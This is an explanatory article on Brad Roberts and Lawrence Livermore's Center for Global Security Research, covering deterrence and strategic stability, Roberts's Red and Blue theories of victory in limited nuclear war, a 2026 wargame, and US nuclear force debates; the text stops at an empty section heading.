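# Brad Roberts and the Center for Global Security Research on deterrence, theories of victory and strategic stability

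## Roberts, the center he directs, and the basic ideas of nuclear deterrence

Brad Roberts is an American specialist in nuclear weapons policy. He was the Pentagon official responsible for nuclear and missile defense policy during President Obama's first term. In 2015 he became director of the Center for Global Security Research (CGSR), a think tank at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, one of the laboratories that design and maintain US nuclear warheads. Most of his work concerns deterrence, which means persuading an adversary not to act by making the expected losses and risks exceed the expected gain. He repeatedly argues that the United States has thought too little about how a war with a nuclear-armed rival would unfold and end.

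### Career

From 1983 to 1995 Roberts was a research fellow at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and for the last nine of those years he also edited *The Washington Quarterly*. He then spent fourteen years at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research organization in Virginia. These dates come from the author's note in *On Theories of Victory, Red and Blue* (Roberts 2020), his monograph on limited war between nuclear powers.

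Roberts was deputy assistant secretary of defense from April 2009 to March 2013, according to *Brad Roberts*, a University of California profile from the Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation. In that post he was policy director ("co-director" in his own author's note) of the Ballistic Missile Defense Review and the Nuclear Posture Review, in which an administration sets out what its nuclear weapons are for and which forces it will keep. Both reviews led him into work on extended deterrence, the promise to deter attacks on allies as well as on one's own country. He has described leading NATO's review of its deterrence posture and setting up comparable arrangements with Japan and South Korea.

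After the Pentagon he went to Stanford University, where he wrote *The Case for U.S. Nuclear Weapons in the 21st Century*. By the time it was published in 2015, he had moved to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. The laboratory's *Roberts takes reins of Laboratory think tank*, an announcement from about three months into the job, gives his start date as late April 2015. A later biography, *Brad Roberts, Ph.D*, from the congressional commission on US-China economic and security relations (USCC), gives September. The announcement is more likely right because it is closer to the event. A January 2026 reading list for a wargame workshop still listed him as the center's director (Center for Global Security Research, 2026), and he later helped write the workshop's summary.

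### The center at Livermore

The Livermore laboratory set up the Center for Global Security Research (CGSR) in 1996. In 2006, when Ronald Lehman was director, the center's *About CGSR* described it as an "outreach effort" of the laboratory, for research on both the technical and policy sides of defense and arms control. Bruce Goodwin, a senior manager at the laboratory, ran the center for the two years before Roberts took over.

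Roberts said he took the job to help "rebuild the bridge between the technical and policy worlds" and to start a national discussion of nuclear weapons and deterrence in the new century. The first aim came from his belief that the national laboratories had lost some of their ability to serve the national interest since the Cold War. He hoped that Livermore and the two other weapons laboratories, Los Alamos and Sandia, would together bring policymakers "a coherent technical message".

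In practice, the center connects Livermore and Washington mostly through people. Michael Albertson, the deputy director, spent 16 years in government and helped negotiate New START, the 2010 treaty that limited US and Russian long-range nuclear forces, as Ibrahim, Long and Ford (2026) note in the list of contributors to *U.S. Future Options for Nuclear Deterrence and Arms Control*. According to the Center for Global Security Research's *Dr. Brian Radzinsky*, Radzinsky was a postdoctoral fellow at CGSR, advised the Pentagon's nuclear policy office from 2023 to 2026, and then returned to the center as a senior fellow. His work for the Pentagon included guidance on how the United States would use nuclear weapons. It is much harder to show that a physicist's finding at Livermore changed a decision in Washington than to document career moves like these.

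The center's events and publications give some measure of its part in the national discussion. The event calendar of the Center for Global Security Research (2021) has 20 entries for 2015 and 43 for 2021. In 2016 the center started a monograph series, the Livermore Papers on Global Security, which had reached number 16 by 2025. It also publishes shorter occasional papers. In one volume from October 2020, described in the Nuclear Security Working Group's *Fit for Purpose*, ten authors considered whether US strategic forces would still suit their task in 2030.

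The center works mainly through workshops. For each one, the staff set a few questions, circulate an annotated bibliography beforehand and usually publish a summary afterwards. The bibliographies are useful because they bring together the views of officials and foreign scholars. *Back from the Brink* (Peczeli, Hoffman and colleagues, 2026) is the bibliography for a May 2026 workshop on nuclear diplomacy between the United States, Russia and China. It includes Secretary of State Marco Rubio's argument that the old two-country treaties no longer fit, and the Chinese scholar Wu Riqiang's argument that China should learn to value reassuring its rivals.

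The center has recently tried to collect data from its meetings as well as hold discussions. *Toward Improved Theories of Victory in Conflicts with Nuclear-Armed Adversaries* (Buchanan, Kearney and colleagues, 2026) reports on a February 2026 workshop whose participants first played a wargame alone, online. Each played the United States in a war that spread from Europe to Korea to Taiwan. At three points, players chose whether to escalate, de-escalate, keep fighting at the same level or end the conflict, while AI programs played the adversaries and allies. The organizers collected 106 complete playthroughs and about 10,900 data points. The same game can be run many times, whereas an ordinary wargame happens once and yields mostly impressions. But the data record the choices of invited nuclear-policy specialists in an online game, and a president in a real war might choose differently.

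Foreign experts take part in a separate set of meetings. In November 2015, a few months after Roberts arrived, CGSR held a workshop on extended deterrence with the Carnegie Endowment and the Pacific Forum. Roberts and Santoro helped summarize it in *Thinking Globally about U.S. Extended Deterrence*. *Europe's Nuclear Future* (Gasser and Coffey, 2025) is the center's reading list for the sixteenth annual conference on the subject at Wilton Park, a British conference venue. *Deterrence Adaptation and the Strategy of Denial* (Albertson, 2026) is the reading list for an Indo-Pacific "Track 1.5" dialogue in the summer of 2026, meaning one in which officials join outside experts without formally negotiating.

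The Center for Global Security Research's annual deterrence workshops began before Roberts arrived. Its *The 2021 Defense Strategy Review and Modern Strategic Conflict (Workshop Summary)* describes the December 2020 workshop as the seventh in the series. Roberts also works outside the center. He and Rebeccah Heinrichs of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, chaired a study group on strategic stability, whose February 2025 report was the subject of a Hudson discussion, *Sustaining Nuclear Peace*. The group concluded that stability, deterrence and security were all eroding faster than before.

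### "Strategic atrophy"

In the preface to his 2020 monograph, Roberts presented the Livermore Papers as a response to "strategic atrophy", which he treated as a widely perceived problem. In this view, American officials after the Cold War neglected the hard questions about deterrence and major-power war because they were occupied with counter-insurgency and other urgent problems.

Roberts relies mainly on the National Defense Strategy Commission, a bipartisan panel that Congress set up to judge the Pentagon's strategy. In November 2018 the commission reported that Pentagon leaders had little consensus about what deterrence means in practice and had trouble explaining how the military would defeat a major power if deterrence failed. Roberts concludes that the gaps are "in concepts" rather than capabilities.

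That goes further than the commission did. Its members also blamed the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq, a long budget crisis and inattention by senior leaders, and Roberts lists those causes before quoting the passages about ideas. A reader could accept every passage he quotes and still think that money and forces were the larger problem.

Roberts argues that Russian and Chinese planners, by contrast, did their "intellectual homework". They studied how the United States fought in Kuwait, Iraq, Kosovo and Afghanistan, then revised their strategies, reorganized their forces and bought weapons to match. This half of his diagnosis is the easier one to check, since doctrines and deployments leave evidence. But a government can work out in detail how to frighten the United States into backing down and still be wrong about how Americans would react.

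The February 2026 workshop suggests that the atrophy has not eased much. Buchanan and colleagues, including Roberts, found that players on the American and allied side shared no framework for building their options except one from a 2006 US military concept of deterrence. If that is typical, it supports the diagnosis and is discouraging for Roberts, who had by then spent almost eleven years trying to start a national discussion. But the evidence comes from the center itself, which exists to produce strategic thought and so has an interest in finding that the country needs more of it.

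### A weapons laboratory's interest

The same worry applies more sharply to nuclear weapons. Livermore had about 9,000 employees and an annual budget above $3.25 billion in July 2026, according to the speaker biographies for the Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation's *Public Policy and Nuclear Threats Boot Camp* (2026). Not all of that money goes to warheads, but warheads are why the laboratory matters in a debate about deterrence. Livermore would have a lot to lose if the United States decided it needed far fewer nuclear weapons, so outsiders have reason to be suspicious when a center it funds finds that the weapons remain necessary.

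Some of Roberts's work concerns subjects closely tied to the laboratory's budget. The Center for Global Security Research's publication list includes three papers he wrote or edited on the laboratories and plants that build and maintain nuclear weapons, dated April 2022, October 2023 and November 2025. In March 2023 a study group that Livermore organized and Roberts chaired reported that the United States should consider a larger arsenal, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Brad Roberts* page. A critic could also take a "coherent technical message" from three weapons laboratories to mean lobbying.

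Roberts's formal answer in the 2020 monograph is that the views are his own and that nobody should attribute them to the laboratory or its sponsors. This disclaimer makes clear that he is responsible for the argument, but it does not change the incentive.

The range of people the Center for Global Security Research publishes and invites is a better reply, though only a partial one. The first Livermore Paper, by Lewis Dunn, was about the US agenda for nuclear disarmament. Speakers in 2021 included Tom Collina, a prominent critic of US nuclear policy, and the physicists Frederick Lamb and Stewart Prager, who spoke about the growing danger of nuclear weapons and what physicists could do to reduce it. Wu Riqiang spoke in 2019 on China's ability to retaliate. But inviting a speaker commits the center to little, and its written output is narrower. Roberts was author, editor or study-group chairman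 for seven of the 16 papers on one list of the center's occasional papers from March 2019 to May 2024.

The strongest point in Roberts's favor is that he had run the Nuclear Posture Review and written his book on the case for nuclear weapons before Livermore hired him, so his salary there can't explain why he holds that view. The view may help explain why he got the job, since a laboratory can choose a sincere advocate as easily as it can influence a neutral one. This doesn't make any particular argument of his false, but some deserve more outside checking than others. His judgments about how many weapons are enough, or how much to spend on building them, need more because the laboratory has a direct interest in the answers. His claims about what Russian and Chinese strategists have written need less, because they don't directly affect that interest and anyone who reads the languages can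 check them.

### Deterrence and stability between two countries

Debates in Roberts's field rely on a handful of terms that are easiest to learn from an invented case. In this one, countries A and B each have ten nuclear missiles in fixed silos, and each knows where the other's silos are. Every missile carries three warheads, and two warheads are enough to destroy a silo.

If A fires first, it needs seven missiles. Their 21 warheads can destroy all ten of B's silos, leaving B with no missiles and A with three to threaten B's cities. B would gain the same advantage by firing first. In quiet times neither country may want a war, but in a crisis each leader knows that waiting could mean losing every missile, and that the other leader knows this too. In *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War*, a set of Harvard lecture slides, Bunn (2026) lists the incentives that could make a leader use nuclear weapons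 first. Two of them apply here. A leader may strike because an attack seems to be coming, or because vulnerable forces could be lost if they aren't used.

If each country now moves five of its missiles onto submarines that the other cannot find, A's first strike can destroy at most five of B's missiles. B can still retaliate with the other five, which carry fifteen warheads. Both countries then have a second-strike capability, meaning nuclear forces able to survive an attack and retaliate. They are also in a state of mutual vulnerability, in which neither can escape devastating retaliation, whoever strikes first. This removes the reason to rush to strike first, a condition specialists call crisis stability.

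This kind of stability can coexist with an arms race. Suppose A builds interceptors that can stop ten incoming warheads, perhaps with some third country in mind. B's planners calculate that after a first strike by A, they would have fifteen warheads left, of which only five would get through. They put another five missiles to sea, so that thirty warheads would survive and twenty would get through. A's planners see a rival building up and order more interceptors. Neither side wants to attack, but each side's precautions give the other a reason to build. Arms-race stability exists when neither side is under that pressure.

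Strategic stability means that rivals have little incentive to strike first in a crisis or to race for decisive advantage in peacetime. Experts disagree about exactly what it requires and, in some places, about what the term means. In a 2025 essay that Peczeli and colleagues summarize, the Chinese scholar Li Bin divides Chinese experts into two schools. One uses roughly the definition above, while the other takes strategic stability to mean a comprehensive stability among nations that rests on many factors. An American negotiator who offers a limit on missiles would therefore have something to discuss with the first school, but the second may think the offer fails to address the main issue.

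Extended deterrence, in which A promises to defend an ally as well as itself, is more complicated. Suppose the ally, C, borders B, and B seizes a strip of C's territory. A can't disarm B, and B can destroy A's cities, so B may doubt that A would run that risk for a strip of another country's land. C may doubt it too, and could then decide to look after itself. Roberts counts among the dangers of American neglect that allies who lose faith in the United States as a guarantor may choose independence.

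Mutual vulnerability gives both countries an overwhelming reason not to launch everything, but it may not deter a smaller attack. If B is losing the fight for that strip, it might fire a single warhead at a military base, betting that A will be too afraid of escalation to answer in kind. Bunn includes this kind of limited use among the ways leaders might deliberately start a nuclear war. As a recent example, his slides cite a 2022 estimate by US agencies that there was a 50 percent chance Vladimir Putin would use nuclear weapons if Ukraine's counteroffensive threatened Crimea.

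## Theories of victory: how Roberts thinks a limited war between nuclear powers is decided

A country that responds to a limited nuclear attack needs some reason to expect that its response will end the war rather than widen it. Roberts calls this reasoning a theory of victory. In the 2020 monograph, he first draws on the dictionary to define the term as "a plausible set of principles for overcoming an enemy", then narrows this to a set of propositions about how and why one side's actions will change the other side's behavior.

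### What the concept adds to strategy

American war colleges teach strategy as the matching of ends, ways and means: the aim, the course of action and the tools. Roberts complains that a plan can match all three without explaining why the enemy would give in. Suppose a plan calls for bombers to destroy an invader's supply depots so that the invader withdraws. The plan has an end, a way and a means, but it also assumes that the invader's leaders will respond to the loss of supplies by withdrawing rather than by using nuclear weapons. That assumption is the plan's theory of victory, and it has to be written down before anyone can test it.

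Roberts takes the term "culminating point" from Clausewitz, the Prussian theorist of war, and uses it for the moment when a leader prefers a settlement to the costs and risks of fighting on. Victory in this sense requires the enemy's leader to choose a settlement, but it doesn't require destroying the enemy's army.

Some of his colleagues prefer the term "theory of success". Roberts thinks that phrase suits a nation's broad strategy, where the aim is seldom to defeat anyone. He uses "victory" here because Russia and China, in his view, treat their conflict with the United States as zero-sum. That reason is weaker for China, because he also quotes a Chinese military text that recommends compromise on the grounds that many crises are not zero-sum. He finds little like it in Russian writing.

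The strategist Colin Gray used the phrase in 1979, when he argued that the United States lacked a theory of victory for nuclear war with the Soviet Union. Without war aims, he asked, on what grounds could the government choose how to use its weapons? Roberts also demands explicit reasoning, but he holds that all-out nuclear war is "indisputably unwinnable in any meaningful sense". He applies the demand to a regional war in which one side makes nuclear threats or fires a few weapons, and he wants a concept for using nuclear weapons to end such a war.

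### Three objections

Roberts answers three objections to making victory the goal. The first is that the word is meaningless because nobody wins a nuclear war. He replies that America's adversaries seem to believe they can win a limited one, and that a taboo on thinking about the problem does nothing to weaken their confidence. This is a good answer if the war stays limited, but the objection is partly about whether it would, and defining victory doesn't settle that question.

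Other critics accept that victory is a meaningful idea but think it a poor guide to making peace. Cian O'Driscoll, a just war theorist, argues that talk of victory invites escalation because fighting to win means fighting hard. Roberts answers that a sound theory has to cover the peace as well as the war. That improves the definition but doesn't address O'Driscoll's worry about how the word affects the people who use it. Roberts values the word's emotional force because leaders owe those they send to war a reason for the sacrifice. But a public that has made sacrifices for victory may reject the compromise that his kind of victory depends on.

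The last objection is that, in practice, leaders rarely say clearly what they want, armies can win battles without securing a good peace, and allies quarrel over terms. Roberts grants nearly all of this and turns each difficulty into a requirement, so a theory of victory must begin with clear political guidance and account for what allies want. This is his weakest reply, because requiring clear guidance changes little if leaders habitually fail to give it.

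### The Red theory

Roberts borrows the wargamers' labels Red, for Russia, China and North Korea, and Blue, for the United States and its allies. He knows of no official document that sets out a Red theory of victory. Roberts pieces one together from Russian military journals, Chinese teaching texts and years of meetings with experts from both countries. It has four steps, each for use if the one before it fails:

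1. Seize territory quickly and make it look too costly to take back, which strategists call a fait accompli.
2. Split the allies from one another and from Washington, so that the United States must fight alone or not at all.
3. Raise the cost of fighting in the region by attacking US forces and allied territory, in extreme cases with shorter-range nuclear weapons.
4. If the army or the regime is in danger, make a limited strike on the US homeland as a reminder that worse could follow.

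The adversary's definition of victory becomes less ambitious as the war goes on. At the first step, winning means securing the territory and proving that the American-backed order in the region has failed. By the fourth, it means having "taught the United States a lesson" while keeping the ability to fight again.

The plan relies on three asymmetries. The most important is in the stakes. Red's leaders think they would care more about the outcome, because the war would be on their borders and might threaten their rule. A senior Chinese expert once listed for Roberts what the United States would have at risk, including its commitment to an ally and its standing with other allies. China saw these all as matters of reputation. The second asymmetry is geography. Red can attack from its own soil, and Washington would see a retaliatory strike on that soil as proportionate, while Moscow or Beijing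 would see it as escalatory. The third is governance. Red's experts tend to think authoritarian governments decide quickly and democracies are easy to paralyze.

Russian military writers describe a "prescribed dosage" of damage, enough to make NATO stop but too little to make it escalate. In 2015 Sergey Brezkun, of Russia's Academy of Military Sciences, proposed limited nuclear strikes early in a war to "sober" the attacker without embittering him. Roberts finds strong evidence that Russia has the doctrine and weapons for this, but no basis for predicting whether or how early it would use them.

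China shares most of the plan but gives nuclear weapons a smaller role. Its policy is not to use them first, and it relies more on conventional missiles, anti-satellite weapons and cyberattacks. Roberts judged in 2020 that China was highly unlikely to use nuclear weapons first even if it was losing a war over Taiwan, because it could accept the loss and wait. Fiona Cunningham and Taylor Fravel reported in 2019 that China doubts anyone could control escalation after a first nuclear strike, according to the reading list that Buchanan and colleagues prepared for the center's February 2026 wargame workshop.

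The same list includes two 2025 studies that disagree about how the war in Ukraine has affected Russia's theory of victory. Researchers at the Center for Naval Analyses found that Russian strategic thinking is largely unchanged and still centers on deploying rapidly and breaking the Western will to fight. Dmitry Adamsky found that Russian experts now consider their pre-2022 deterrence strategy obsolete and are looking for ways to make their threats credible again. Both could be true if Russia has the same aim but no longer trusts its means of achieving it. In that case, Blue would face a Russia more willing to rely on nuclear threats.

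### The Blue theory

Roberts builds his answer on the escalation calculus, a leader's estimate of the benefits, costs and risks of raising the level of a conflict. Red's plan depends on confidence in that estimate, and Roberts wants Blue to remove that confidence. Missile defenses and satellite networks that survive attack would reduce the benefits Red expects. Better conventional forces and a credible threat to respond would raise the expected cost and the risk that something much worse will follow. In his experience, American experts often think only about the cost.

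He also disputes all three asymmetries. He argues that the United States would be fighting for its credibility everywhere and to influence what the world learns about the usefulness of nuclear weapons. He expects democracies to unite under attack and autocrats to discover that they have little legitimacy. An attack on the US homeland would give Americans a new and larger stake in the war. Blue wins if it preserves its allies' sovereignty, the regional order and its own standing as a protector.

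Roberts considered and rejected two other organizing ideas. He wrote that deterrence was too closely tied to nuclear strategy and the Cold War, and was unlikely to produce much new thinking about how to win. He considered escalation control impossible against a major nuclear power because the United States could not prevent the enemy's next move. He called his own approach "counter-escalation".

Roberts no longer rejects "intra-war deterrence". His 2025 monograph, *Between Tragedy and Catastrophe*, makes it the guiding idea, according to the summary by Buchanan and colleagues. *Project Atom 2024*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), defines the term as influencing an enemy's actions during a conflict. The change is smaller than it looks, since Roberts had adapted his escalation calculus from a "deterrence calculus" that the US Joint Staff published in 2006. He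 still rejects escalation control, though the two ideas are similar. Ifri, a French research institute, defined intra-war deterrence as the ability to limit escalation once a conflict has begun.

### A war in the Baltic

Roberts sets out NATO's aims and moves for each stage of a war with Russia. In a hypothetical case that illustrates his reasoning, Russian troops are preparing to cross into eastern Latvia and occupy a border district.

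To go ahead, Moscow must believe that NATO will still be arguing when the occupation is complete and that American reinforcements will arrive too late. Blue's counter is a multinational force already in place on NATO's northern flank, with troops from the alliance's three nuclear powers, the United States, Britain and France. Russia would have to kill soldiers from many countries, and NATO must believe that Moscow expects this to lead to a long war. Roberts admits that Moscow might instead see the force as a tempting target, as Japan did at Pearl Harbor.

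Russia crosses anyway, then hits a Polish rail junction but spares Germany, betting that fear will divide the allies. NATO moves more forces into the threatened countries, and the allies show their own resolve. NATO is betting that attacks will unite its members and that the victims will press Washington for a decisive result, increasing Russia's risk.

As the counterattack begins, Russia fires conventional missiles at the ports and airfields that American troops need. NATO disperses its forces and strikes bases inside Russia that support the invasion. Moscow must believe that losses will break the American will to continue, while NATO must believe that Russian leaders will see the strikes on their soil as limited. Those leaders have a reason not to, because the war is much closer to Russia than to the United States.

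Russia's army in Latvia is now close to defeat, and Moscow detonates one nuclear weapon over a Polish airbase. Moscow expects this to remind NATO that Latvia matters more to Russia than to the West. In Roberts's plan, NATO replies with a proportionate nuclear strike and prepares further forces. It can do so from within Europe through nuclear sharing, under which some allies' aircraft would carry American bombs. NATO expects its reply to show Russian leaders that they misjudged its resolve.

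Moscow can then fire again, attack the United States or give up the district. Roberts's theory works if it gives up the district.

Most of the conflict Roberts describes never reaches this stage and stays in the Gray Zone, which he defines as conflict without armed hostilities, such as Russian interference in elections or China's building of bases on disputed reefs. In war Red tries to force hard choices on Blue, but in the Gray Zone it moves in steps so small that Blue never has to decide whether to defend anything. Victory for Blue would mean that Russian and Chinese leaders accept the existing order or try to change it only by peaceful political means. A lesser victory would be for their threats to stop working. Roberts wants a long-term program modeled on NSC 68, the 1950 document behind the Cold War strategy of containment. He also expects Blue to outlast the governments in Moscow and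 Beijing, though this is more a hope than an explanation of how that would happen.

### Would Russia stop?

The weakest point in the plan is the nuclear exchange. Roberts calls it wishful thinking for Russia to expect the West to back down after a limited nuclear strike. He argues that Americans would be enraged as well as sobered, and he compares the mistake to those of imperial Japan and Saddam Hussein. Yet in his own plan NATO makes a limited nuclear strike, and he expects Russia to back down because its leaders would understand that going further would give the West a larger stake. A Russian planner could likewise argue that the West would back down because going further would give Russia a larger stake.

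Roberts sees part of the difficulty. He concedes that Blue's reply might enrage Red's leaders, or that they might have expected it and absorbed it. He also doubts that anyone can inflict exactly the right amount of pain, especially when the two sides have roughly equal stakes. But he argues elsewhere that NATO's stake in such a war would be no smaller than Russia's. Unless NATO's stake is much larger, his reasoning implies that the proportionate reply is unpromising in the war for which he proposes it.

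The best defense of the Blue bet is that the two sides would be demanding different things. Russia would strike to get NATO to abandon an ally, whereas NATO would respond to get Russia to withdraw with its government and territory intact. There may also be more reasons for restraint than strategists usually list. A 2023 paper from the National Institute for Public Policy criticizes accounts of leaders' decisions for omitting the disincentives to nuclear escalation, and draws on older strategic writing to restore them.

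According to a summary by Buchanan and colleagues, a 2024 RAND study by Alexandra Evans and her co-authors used three crises between nuclear powers to examine strategies that work by inflicting harm. These strategies assume that there is a "sweet spot", painful enough to make the enemy concede but not enough to provoke large-scale nuclear retaliation, and that leaders can find it during a crisis. The cases cast serious doubt on both assumptions, partly because leaders facing losses may react unpredictably. This counts against both Russia's "prescribed dosage" and NATO's proportionate reply. Another RAND team, writing about a war over Taiwan, preferred denial, which means destroying the ships and aircraft an invader needs. Roberts's plan includes denial in its early stages, and the RAND work is a reason to give denial more weight.

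The war in Ukraine offers some evidence for Red's expectation of Western caution. *Averting acute escalation in Russia's war against Ukraine*, a 2025 article, finds that Russian nuclear intimidation had some success in constraining Western military aid. But Russia was making threats over a country outside NATO, and an actual nuclear strike on an ally might produce a very different reaction. The article also concludes that facing down Russian threats was essential for deterrence, which supports Roberts's view.

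Specialists have not settled how a limited war between nuclear powers is decided. CSIS's *Project Atom 2025* contains several strategies for managing escalation with China, which differ on how useful nuclear weapons are for deterrence. The Heritage Foundation's *Learning to Love the Bomb?* goes further than Roberts in treating limited nuclear war as something a country might rationally start and even win. In War on the Rocks' *On the Need for a Blue Theory of Victory*, a short version of his monograph, Roberts answered American skeptics and criticized those who think no enemy would dare to use nuclear weapons. That is a fair reply to complacency, but it doesn't explain why Russia would stop after the first exchange.

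### Must the aggressor be punished?

Suppose Russia does offer to stop after a nuclear attack on Poland. A return to the old border would leave the attacker in power and free to try again. Roberts calls the need for punishment a "central, unresolved question". During the Korean War, many argued that leaving the aggressor unpunished would encourage others. Fred Iklé, who wrote a classic study of how wars end, thought punishment was an ineffective way to end them. Roberts says nobody should wish the dilemma away, but then adds that, in theory, Blue will never face it because strong strategic nuclear forces make any nuclear escalation too risky. That answer wishes the dilemma away because it assumes deterrence works, while his theory is supposed to cover the case in which deterrence has already failed.

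The question affects whether the fighting can stop. Buchanan and colleagues summarize Reid Pauly's 2024 argument that a threat works only if the target believes it will escape punishment by complying. If Russian leaders expect NATO to pursue them whatever they do, NATO's proportionate reply gives them no reason to give up the district. NATO would have to decide early which punishments it was willing to forgo, and then persuade Moscow that all the allies agreed.

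### What the 2026 wargame tested

Specialists took up these questions in the Livermore center's February 2026 wargame. In the scenario, Russia invaded a Baltic state, began to lose and used four nuclear weapons against NATO. After earlier solo rounds against AI opponents, people played all sides at the workshop. Buchanan and colleagues report that the Blue and allied players generally wanted a reply that would "sober but not enrage" Russia, a Russian formula that Roberts had criticized six years earlier.

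In the solo rounds, half the players escalated at the first decision, with a clear preference for conventional weapons. The Red players at the workshop saw this restraint as weakness and generally fought on, which seems to favor a nuclear response. But Russia specialists there thought the worst outcome for Moscow was for NATO to keep fighting conventionally, which would wear down Russian forces without the dramatic escalation that might split the alliance. The organizers found "no silver bullet." Escalation by Blue sometimes worked and sometimes failed disastrously. The game does not clearly test Roberts's premise, because its summary describes NATO's response as conventional only in one place and as a limited nuclear response in another.

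Some results bear on his theory more directly. One Russian strike had sunk a French aircraft carrier, and participants feared that France would retaliate alone and that Moscow would hold Washington responsible. A measured reply is hard to deliver when more than one government can fire. Roberts's idea of victory depends on what would bring each side to a culminating point, but players gave this only cursory attention at the first decision. They doubted that a punitive victory was feasible against a nuclear power, and some preferred economic measures. Many concluded that the best Blue could realistically achieve, with uncomfortable compromises, was "sustained control over escalation dynamics", which is close to the goal Roberts had called impossible.

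A simulation by the Heritage Foundation (2026) was more encouraging for Blue. With American shorter-range nuclear weapons in the region, China used nuclear weapons first in about 10 percent of runs, compared with 15 percent in the baseline. Blue won in 35 percent of runs, and another 31 percent ended in negotiation. But the model's decision rules determine how often the simulated Beijing can back down, so these percentages reflect the model's assumptions more than the likely behavior of China's leaders.

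Games played by people can expose confusion, as when Blue players in earlier games at the center used "proportionality" in different senses. They can also compare choices under controlled conditions. Andrew Reddie and Bethany Goldblum used an online game and survey experiments to study whether having lower-yield weapons makes nuclear use more likely, and found limited support for the idea, according to Buchanan and colleagues. But no game can reproduce the fear and anger that would follow a real nuclear attack, and Roberts's disagreement with Russian planners is largely about how people feeling that fear and anger would behave.

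Another problem is that the AI opponents in the center's solo rounds rarely escalated, and their core training material was the center's own publications and reading list. The solo results therefore show how American specialists act against a Red based largely on the center's existing views. Buchanan and colleagues note that even with human opponents, analysts may be unable to tell whether a theory failed because it was wrong or because the players applied it badly. The center plans more online games and a separate report on the data.

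## Nuclear forces and stability with Russia and China

In the Baltic war that Roberts imagines, NATO's nuclear reply would take only a few weapons, but Pentagon planners still have to decide how large an arsenal should back them. In 2015 Roberts argued that the United States should not make further nuclear cuts unilaterally. In 2023 he chaired a group that wanted the country to prepare to enlarge its arsenal.

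### The case of the 2015 book

Roberts's *The Case for U.S. Nuclear Weapons in the 21st Century* disputes the common view that the United States could and should do more to reduce its nuclear arsenal. His first premise is that advocates of disarmament have ignored what happened when the United States tried. In the early 1990s it brought home and destroyed thousands of nuclear weapons kept overseas, and later presidents gave the remaining ones a smaller role in relations with Russia and China. Other countries had plenty of time to follow its example.

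He also holds that the other nuclear-armed states were not ready to join in. In the interview *China's Emergence as a Second Nuclear Peer*, Roberts (2023) recalled that the Obama administration was willing to go beyond New START's modest cuts but Russia was not. Offers of dialogue to China and North Korea produced no results.

The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, quotes Roberts's warning that adversaries "may believe that they can engage in nuclear coercion and blackmail". Todd Moenster, an Air Force officer who reviewed Roberts's book for *Strategic Studies Quarterly*, notes that Roberts concentrates on Russia, China and North Korea, and complains that he says too little about Iran.

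Allies matter to the argument because many could build nuclear weapons but have chosen to rely on American ones instead. If they lose confidence in that protection, an American cut could lead to more nuclear-armed countries. Roberts (2020) repeated the warning in a January article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, predicting that one-sided American steps would encourage worried allies to arm themselves.

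Roberts concludes from these premises that the United States should keep its deterrent and continue working patiently toward conditions in which everyone could disarm. He accepts the elimination of nuclear weapons as a worthy goal.

The premises support keeping a strong arsenal better than they support any particular size. If the United States has more warheads than it needs, it can safely cut some whatever Russia does. Allies may also care more about whether an American president would fight for them than about the number of warheads. In the January 2020 article, Roberts himself links the crisis of confidence among allies to President Trump's comments suggesting that he would not defend them.

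### Smaller and slower forces

The Obama administration considered several proposals for reducing nuclear danger. *On Adapting Nuclear Deterrence to Reduce Nuclear Risk* (Roberts, 2020) reports that officials wanted to know whether each one would reduce a real risk, whether it might create new ones, and what the net effect would be.

One proposal was de-alerting, which means changing missiles so that they take longer to launch, to give a president more time to discover that a warning was false. Most officials doubted that accidental launch was a significant risk, and they worried that in a crisis both sides would rush to put their missiles back on alert, much as armies mobilized against each other in August 1914.

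Another was minimum deterrence, the idea that a very small nuclear force is enough to deter an attack. In 2010 Bruce Blair and his co-authors argued that deterrence would hold even if the United States could be sure of destroying only ten cities in retaliation. Roberts answers that this might be true, but such a force gives a president no proportionate response to a smaller attack and no plan if deterrence fails. Threatening cities also conflicts with the US policy of not intentionally targeting civilians.

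Roberts also opposes retiring the land-based missiles. Former defense secretary William Perry wanted to scrap them, and the main argument for doing so is the risk of accidental launch. Roberts replies that an attacker now has to destroy more than 400 targets across the American interior. Without the silos, he argues, only a few important bases would be left, and more countries could imagine disarming the United States. The growth of China's arsenal weakens this argument. Attacking 400 silos with two warheads each would take 800 warheads, and the group Roberts later chaired expected China to have well over a thousand long-range warheads by 2036. The silos would still force China to use more warheads in such an attack, but China would have enough to carry it out.

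### What stability meant in 2010

A Council on Foreign Relations task force observed in 2009 that Washington had not decided whether China was a "small Russia" to deter or a "large North Korea" to defend against. The choice matters because the United States relies on the threat of retaliation against Russia but builds interceptors against North Korea. The Jamestown Foundation's *The U.S.-China Strategic Security Relationship and the Nuclear Posture Review Report* explains that the 2010 Nuclear Posture Review, which Roberts helped direct, put China in the same category as Russia.

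The two relationships still called for different approaches. Russia and the United States held more than 90 percent of the world's nuclear weapons, so stability between them meant further negotiated limits and forces that left neither side tempted to attack first. Stability with China meant starting a conversation. According to *China and the 2021 US Nuclear Posture Review*, Roberts's (2021) testimony to the congressional commission on US-China relations, this approach to China rested on American officials' assumptions that the two countries were not fundamentally adversaries and that any serious military problem between them lay in the future.

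The companion review of missile defense signaled restraint by announcing that the United States would not try to shield its territory from large Russian or Chinese attacks and would rely on nuclear deterrence to prevent them. In the 2023 interview, Roberts says that Chinese officials took this as appeasement and a reason to push harder, so later US documents could not repeat that message.

By January 2020 he had concluded that four premises of American policy since the Cold War had all failed:

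- Russia would become a partner, and arms control would help to make it one.
- Nuclear weapons were becoming less important, and conventional superiority would cover any added risk.
- The military relationship with China could develop without becoming competitive.
- The United States could build missile defenses against North Korea and Iran without worrying much about how Russia and China would respond.

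The last of these raises the question of how far American policy caused the Chinese buildup. Roberts doubts that it did. He points out that China went from about 20 missiles able to reach the United States to an expected 360, while the United States went from no homeland interceptors to 44. But if an American first strike destroyed 15 of the original 20 missiles, the United States could fire eight interceptors at each of the remaining five. A Chinese planner therefore had good reason to want more missiles, though probably not 360. Roberts's preferred explanation, that Xi Jinping wants an arsenal that suits a leading world power, could plausibly account for the rest. Still, Roberts reported in his 2021 testimony that Chinese planners fear a combined attack by US conventional weapons and missile defenses, and he gives that fear too little weight in the interview.

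### One review instead of several

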